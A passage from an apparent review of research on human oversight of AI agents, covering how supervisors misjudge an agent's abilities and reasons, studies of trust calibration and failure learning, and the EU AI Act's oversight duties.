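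People can say that a robot "thought" something without believing that it has a mind. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, notes that few studies of people and robots are designed to find out whether people hold that belief. Someone who says of an autonomous truck, "It thought the road was clear," may just be describing a sensor reading. The explanation is wrong if the truck has no sensor that could detect whether the road is clear.

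In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) also collected reasons from 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten videos, the drone got into difficulty, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action before explaining their choice. One wrote, "The camera broke, I couldn't continue the flight path." People could give reasons like this even though they found it hard to choose the right action. The reasons were for their own choices, and the researchers used them as a sign that people were engaged and understood the task.

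The participants held the AI and its developer about equally responsible for a crash, which Faas and colleagues interpret as treating the AI as a moral agent. They warn that supervisors who see an AI this way may wrongly assume that its recommendations take moral considerations into account. This would be similar to the first truck supervisor's mistake about what the truck could see.

To test all three steps, researchers would tell some people that the truck recognises pedestrians and tell others that it doesn't. Everyone would watch the same drive and say why the truck slowed down, and the researchers would compare the answers with the sensor log. The best-known experiments on expectations instead measure whether people predict an agent's successes, rely on it sensibly or accept it, so the last step, from a mistaken belief to a wrong reason, is mostly an inference.

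Other studies only weakly suggest that beliefs about an agent's abilities affect the reasons people give. In Penney's study, the viewer who inferred that a StarCraft player was following a program had been told that the player was an AI. Roundtree and colleagues attributed an expectation to swarm operators but never measured it.

### Generalising from one answer to another

Much of what people believe about a language model comes from seeing it answer a few questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from those answers. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks.

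For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. BERT, a small language model, was trained to predict when they would. The average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, so seeing a mistake seems to affect people's beliefs more than seeing a success.

People often generalise about a model's abilities in ways that would make sense for a person. Participants who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic. Llama-2 70B, an older model, solved the economics problem but got the arithmetic wrong. A supervisor who expects the same of an agent might say its budget is right because it added up the figures, when it had guessed the total.

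Vafa and colleagues then tested whether such beliefs would lead people to use models for the right questions. They scored each belief with

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and α is the extra weight on wrong answers. Someone who uses an answer only when at least 99% sure of it corresponds to an α of 99. The table shows average scores, rescaled so that 1 is the best possible.

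| Certainty the person requires | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of eight models in the first row and the worst in the last. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The last row only weakly supports that conclusion. With an α of 99, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong, so the score is close to people's average doubt about those answers. Scores of 0.379 and 0.392 both mean people would give a wrong answer roughly a 60% chance of being right. The difference between the models is tiny and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs were also BERT's predictions of what people would think. It seems safer to conclude that people would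 be overconfident about all of these models' mistakes.

Participants in the experiment predicted whether a model would be right, but did not have to say why it was. The models are also old, so the abilities that surprised people in 2024 are a poor guide to today's agents. People may well still generalise about models as they would about a person, although Vafa and colleagues expect this to change as people learn more about language models.

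### What a confident explanation adds

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 301 people judged how likely a model's answers were to be correct. They saw each answer with the model's explanation, but not the probability the model assigned to the answer, which the researchers call its confidence.

The researchers used AUC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The table covers the 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations.

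| Model | The model's own confidence | People's confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the readers. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 were right only about half the time, and participants used to better results had some reason to expect more. Those expectations don't explain the low scores in the table, which depend on how people ranked the answers, not on their overall confidence.

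The other 179 participants read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people read only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". If people treat length as a sign of knowledge, a long trace could lead a supervisor to believe that an agent checked more than it did.

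Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, which gives a measure of how much they relied on the model. They agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, their answers were right 33% of the time and the model's were right 39% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues did not ask them to justify agreeing or disagreeing.

### Learning where an agent fails

People can correct some of their beliefs about an agent by working with it and seeing the results. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) with an assembly-line game. An AI called Marvin labelled each object as defective or not, and players either accepted the label or pressed a button to get the correct one. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button.

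If Marvin's verdict has a probability p of being right, accepting it earns an average of

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

so accepting pays only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right. Players couldn't judge the objects themselves. They had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

This learning can be uneven. Marvin failed on every small circle. After losing money on a small red one, one player learned to reject Marvin's verdicts on small red circles but kept accepting them on small blue ones. Later the player rejected the verdicts on blue ones but made a mistake on a red one. After about 45 rounds, the player worked out that colour was irrelevant. The player's early belief was too narrow, although distrusting Marvin on all small objects would have been too broad.

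Players earned less when Marvin's failures followed a more complicated rule or when the objects had more features. Random failures were even harder for them. Players still improved with practice when Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects covered by the rule and was always right about the others. When Marvin also failed on 15% of the other objects, the share of players who chose correctly stayed near 50%.

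Caution may explain part of that poor result. With a 15% chance of error, accepting a verdict earned an average of 1 cent, so players had little reason to keep taking the risk. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it is.

The game measured players' reliance on Marvin. The researchers had generated Marvin's failures from an arbitrary rule, so a player could learn exactly when it failed without having any idea why. A player could justify rejecting a verdict by saying that Marvin is usually wrong about such cases, but that doesn't explain how Marvin reached the verdict.

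An accurate belief about what makes an agent fail can help people prevent the failure, as well as decide when to switch the agent off. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes agents that researchers had trained to stop attacking in certain situations. One failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood this could lure enemies out of that corner and keep using the agent. The study reports the players' teamwork, but not the quality of the reasons they gave.

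### Stating error rates

Telling people how often an agent is wrong takes much less time than practice. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tried this with an assistant that highlighted meeting requests in emails. In a preliminary test, people expected the assistant, on average, to be right 75% of the time. The researchers then set its accuracy to 50% so that it would disappoint most users.

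Researchers tested three ways to prepare people to use an assistant that highlights sentences containing requests. One stated the assistant's accuracy, another gave examples of how it recognised a request, and the third let people adjust how readily it highlighted sentences. In two studies, with 150 and 400 participants, these methods changed key aspects of people's expectations. The assistant had two versions, and the methods also made people more satisfied with the more annoying one, whose errors were mostly missed requests, and more willing to accept it.

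The other version mostly highlighted sentences that weren't requests, such as "Yesterday's meeting was good." People accepted it more readily and thought it was more accurate, although both versions were right half the time. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that a false highlight is easier to deal with, since users can ignore it but have to schedule a missed meeting by hand. People's impressions of accuracy evidently depended on the kind of mistake as well as the number.

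Acceptance is a questionable goal for supervision. A user who is happier with an assistant that is wrong half the time isn't necessarily better at spotting its errors, and the study didn't test whether people could explain those errors. The truck's supervisor also can't work out which reason to believe from a single error rate, because a truck that gets 95% of manoeuvres right may or may not recognise children.

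More specific figures would help. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how a system performs on particular groups of cases. The truck's supervisors could be told that it does not detect pedestrians but responds reliably to wheel slip. This would correct both supervisors' beliefs about what the truck can sense.

An agent could instead say how sure it is each time. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, for example "I am not sure" when the probability was low. In those judgements, people's confidence tracked the model's accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence, and people's own answers to the questions did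 not become more accurate, since they could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one.

The method also depends on the agent's confidence being informative. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that models' confidence is still poorly matched to reality, particularly in agents, which must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather more evidence, check a result or ask for help. A single statement of confidence at the end would not show, for example, that an agent was rightly confident in its final calculation but wrongly confident that it had found the right web page.

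### Practice, and what happens after an update

Showing people failures during training can make them better at noticing failures later, according to research cited by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They also cite a review that found inconsistent benefits from training and from displaying confidence scores. Any benefit may also fade quickly, as it seemed to for the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues.

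The kind of feedback supervisors get probably affects how accurate their stated reasons are. Telling the truck's supervisor that the truck failed to slow down for a child corrects the belief that it recognises children. If supervisors hear only that "the last three approvals were wrong", they have to guess the cause and may replace one wrong belief with another. Practice could include asking supervisors why the agent acted, then showing them a rerun with the supposed cause removed. This would train them to give accurate reasons, a skill the existing experiments mostly don't measure.

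Even accurate beliefs about an AI can become harmful when the AI changes. Bansal and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments, in which an update that made an AI more accurate could hurt the team's performance if it introduced errors where people had learned to trust the AI.

The payoffs from the Marvin game show how this can happen. Suppose Marvin fails on small circles, which make up 10% of objects, and a player has learned to reject exactly those verdicts. The player earns an average of 0.90 × 4 = 3.6 cents per object. An update then fixes the small circles but makes Marvin fail on large squares, which make up 5%. Marvin now makes half as many errors. But the player still rejects its verdicts on small circles and accepts those on large squares, and earns

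0.85 × 4 − 0.05 × 16 = 2.6 cents.

Bansal and colleagues recommend updates that avoid new errors in familiar cases. Developers of a general-purpose agent would find that hard to promise, because they can't list all the cases users have come to rely on. If they described what changed and gave a few examples of new failures, supervisors would at least know which beliefs to check.

There is little recent evidence about which patterns of failure people can learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies have compared these patterns. Experiments with GPT-4 or a simulated assembly line can't show how long training stays useful for someone whose browser agent changes every few months.

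### What effective oversight requires

Accurate expectations are only part of what a supervisor needs. Sterz and colleagues argue that human oversight is effective if the supervisor meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: they can actually change what the system does or what results from it.
- *Epistemic access*: they know enough about the situation, the risks and the effects of stepping in.
- *Self-control*: they can decide what to do and carry it out, which exhaustion or boredom may prevent.
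- *Fitting intentions*: they want to reduce the risks and have no conflicting aim.

In their view, the first three also make the supervisor morally responsible. Beliefs about an agent's abilities mainly affect the second. The supervisor doesn't need complete knowledge. Someone who knows the truck can't recognise people may be able to protect the child without knowing about the leaves.

Having to explain a decision can help or harm oversight. Sterz and colleagues expect it to make people more attentive, but they warn that someone who must write a report after overruling a system may go along with it if they lack a good explanation. A supervisor with a vague but justified suspicion may then defer to an agent because "it must have seen something" is easier to write down than the suspicion.

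Faas and colleagues tested the effect of limiting a supervisor's choices. A simulated AI removed unsafe actions, leaving participants with six, four, two or one. In the first nine videos, the remaining actions always included a correct one. People with only one action chose correctly more often and faster than everyone else. They also felt less responsible for a crash, felt less that they had caused it, and felt less knowledgeable. Accuracy and felt responsibility didn't differ significantly among people with two, four or six actions.

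The improvement therefore appeared only when participants had no real choice. They could still reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. They may have been right to feel less knowledgeable, because a person with only one action to choose has little need to work out why it is the right one. If asked later to justify the action, such a supervisor might only be able to say that the system allowed no other.

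### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns part of this into a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
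- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring the system safely to a halt.

Article 26 adds that the organisations using such systems must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Overseers therefore have to know what a system can and can't do, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require them to say why it produced a particular output. The closest requirement is to interpret output correctly. If the truck counted as a high-risk system, a supervisor who took its slowing down as a sign that it had seen the child would have misinterpreted its output. A general accuracy figure would hardly be enough to prevent this, because it doesn't show any specific limitation.

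Sterz and colleagues criticise the list for mentioning a system's output but not its input, which can matter just as much. The truck example supports this criticism, since both supervisors were mistaken about what the truck could sense. The omission may be less serious than it seems, because the first duty covers limitations, and being unable to recognise people is clearly one. Sterz and colleagues also consider the list vague, and expect that technical standards and courts will have to settle how much understanding is enough.

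These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.
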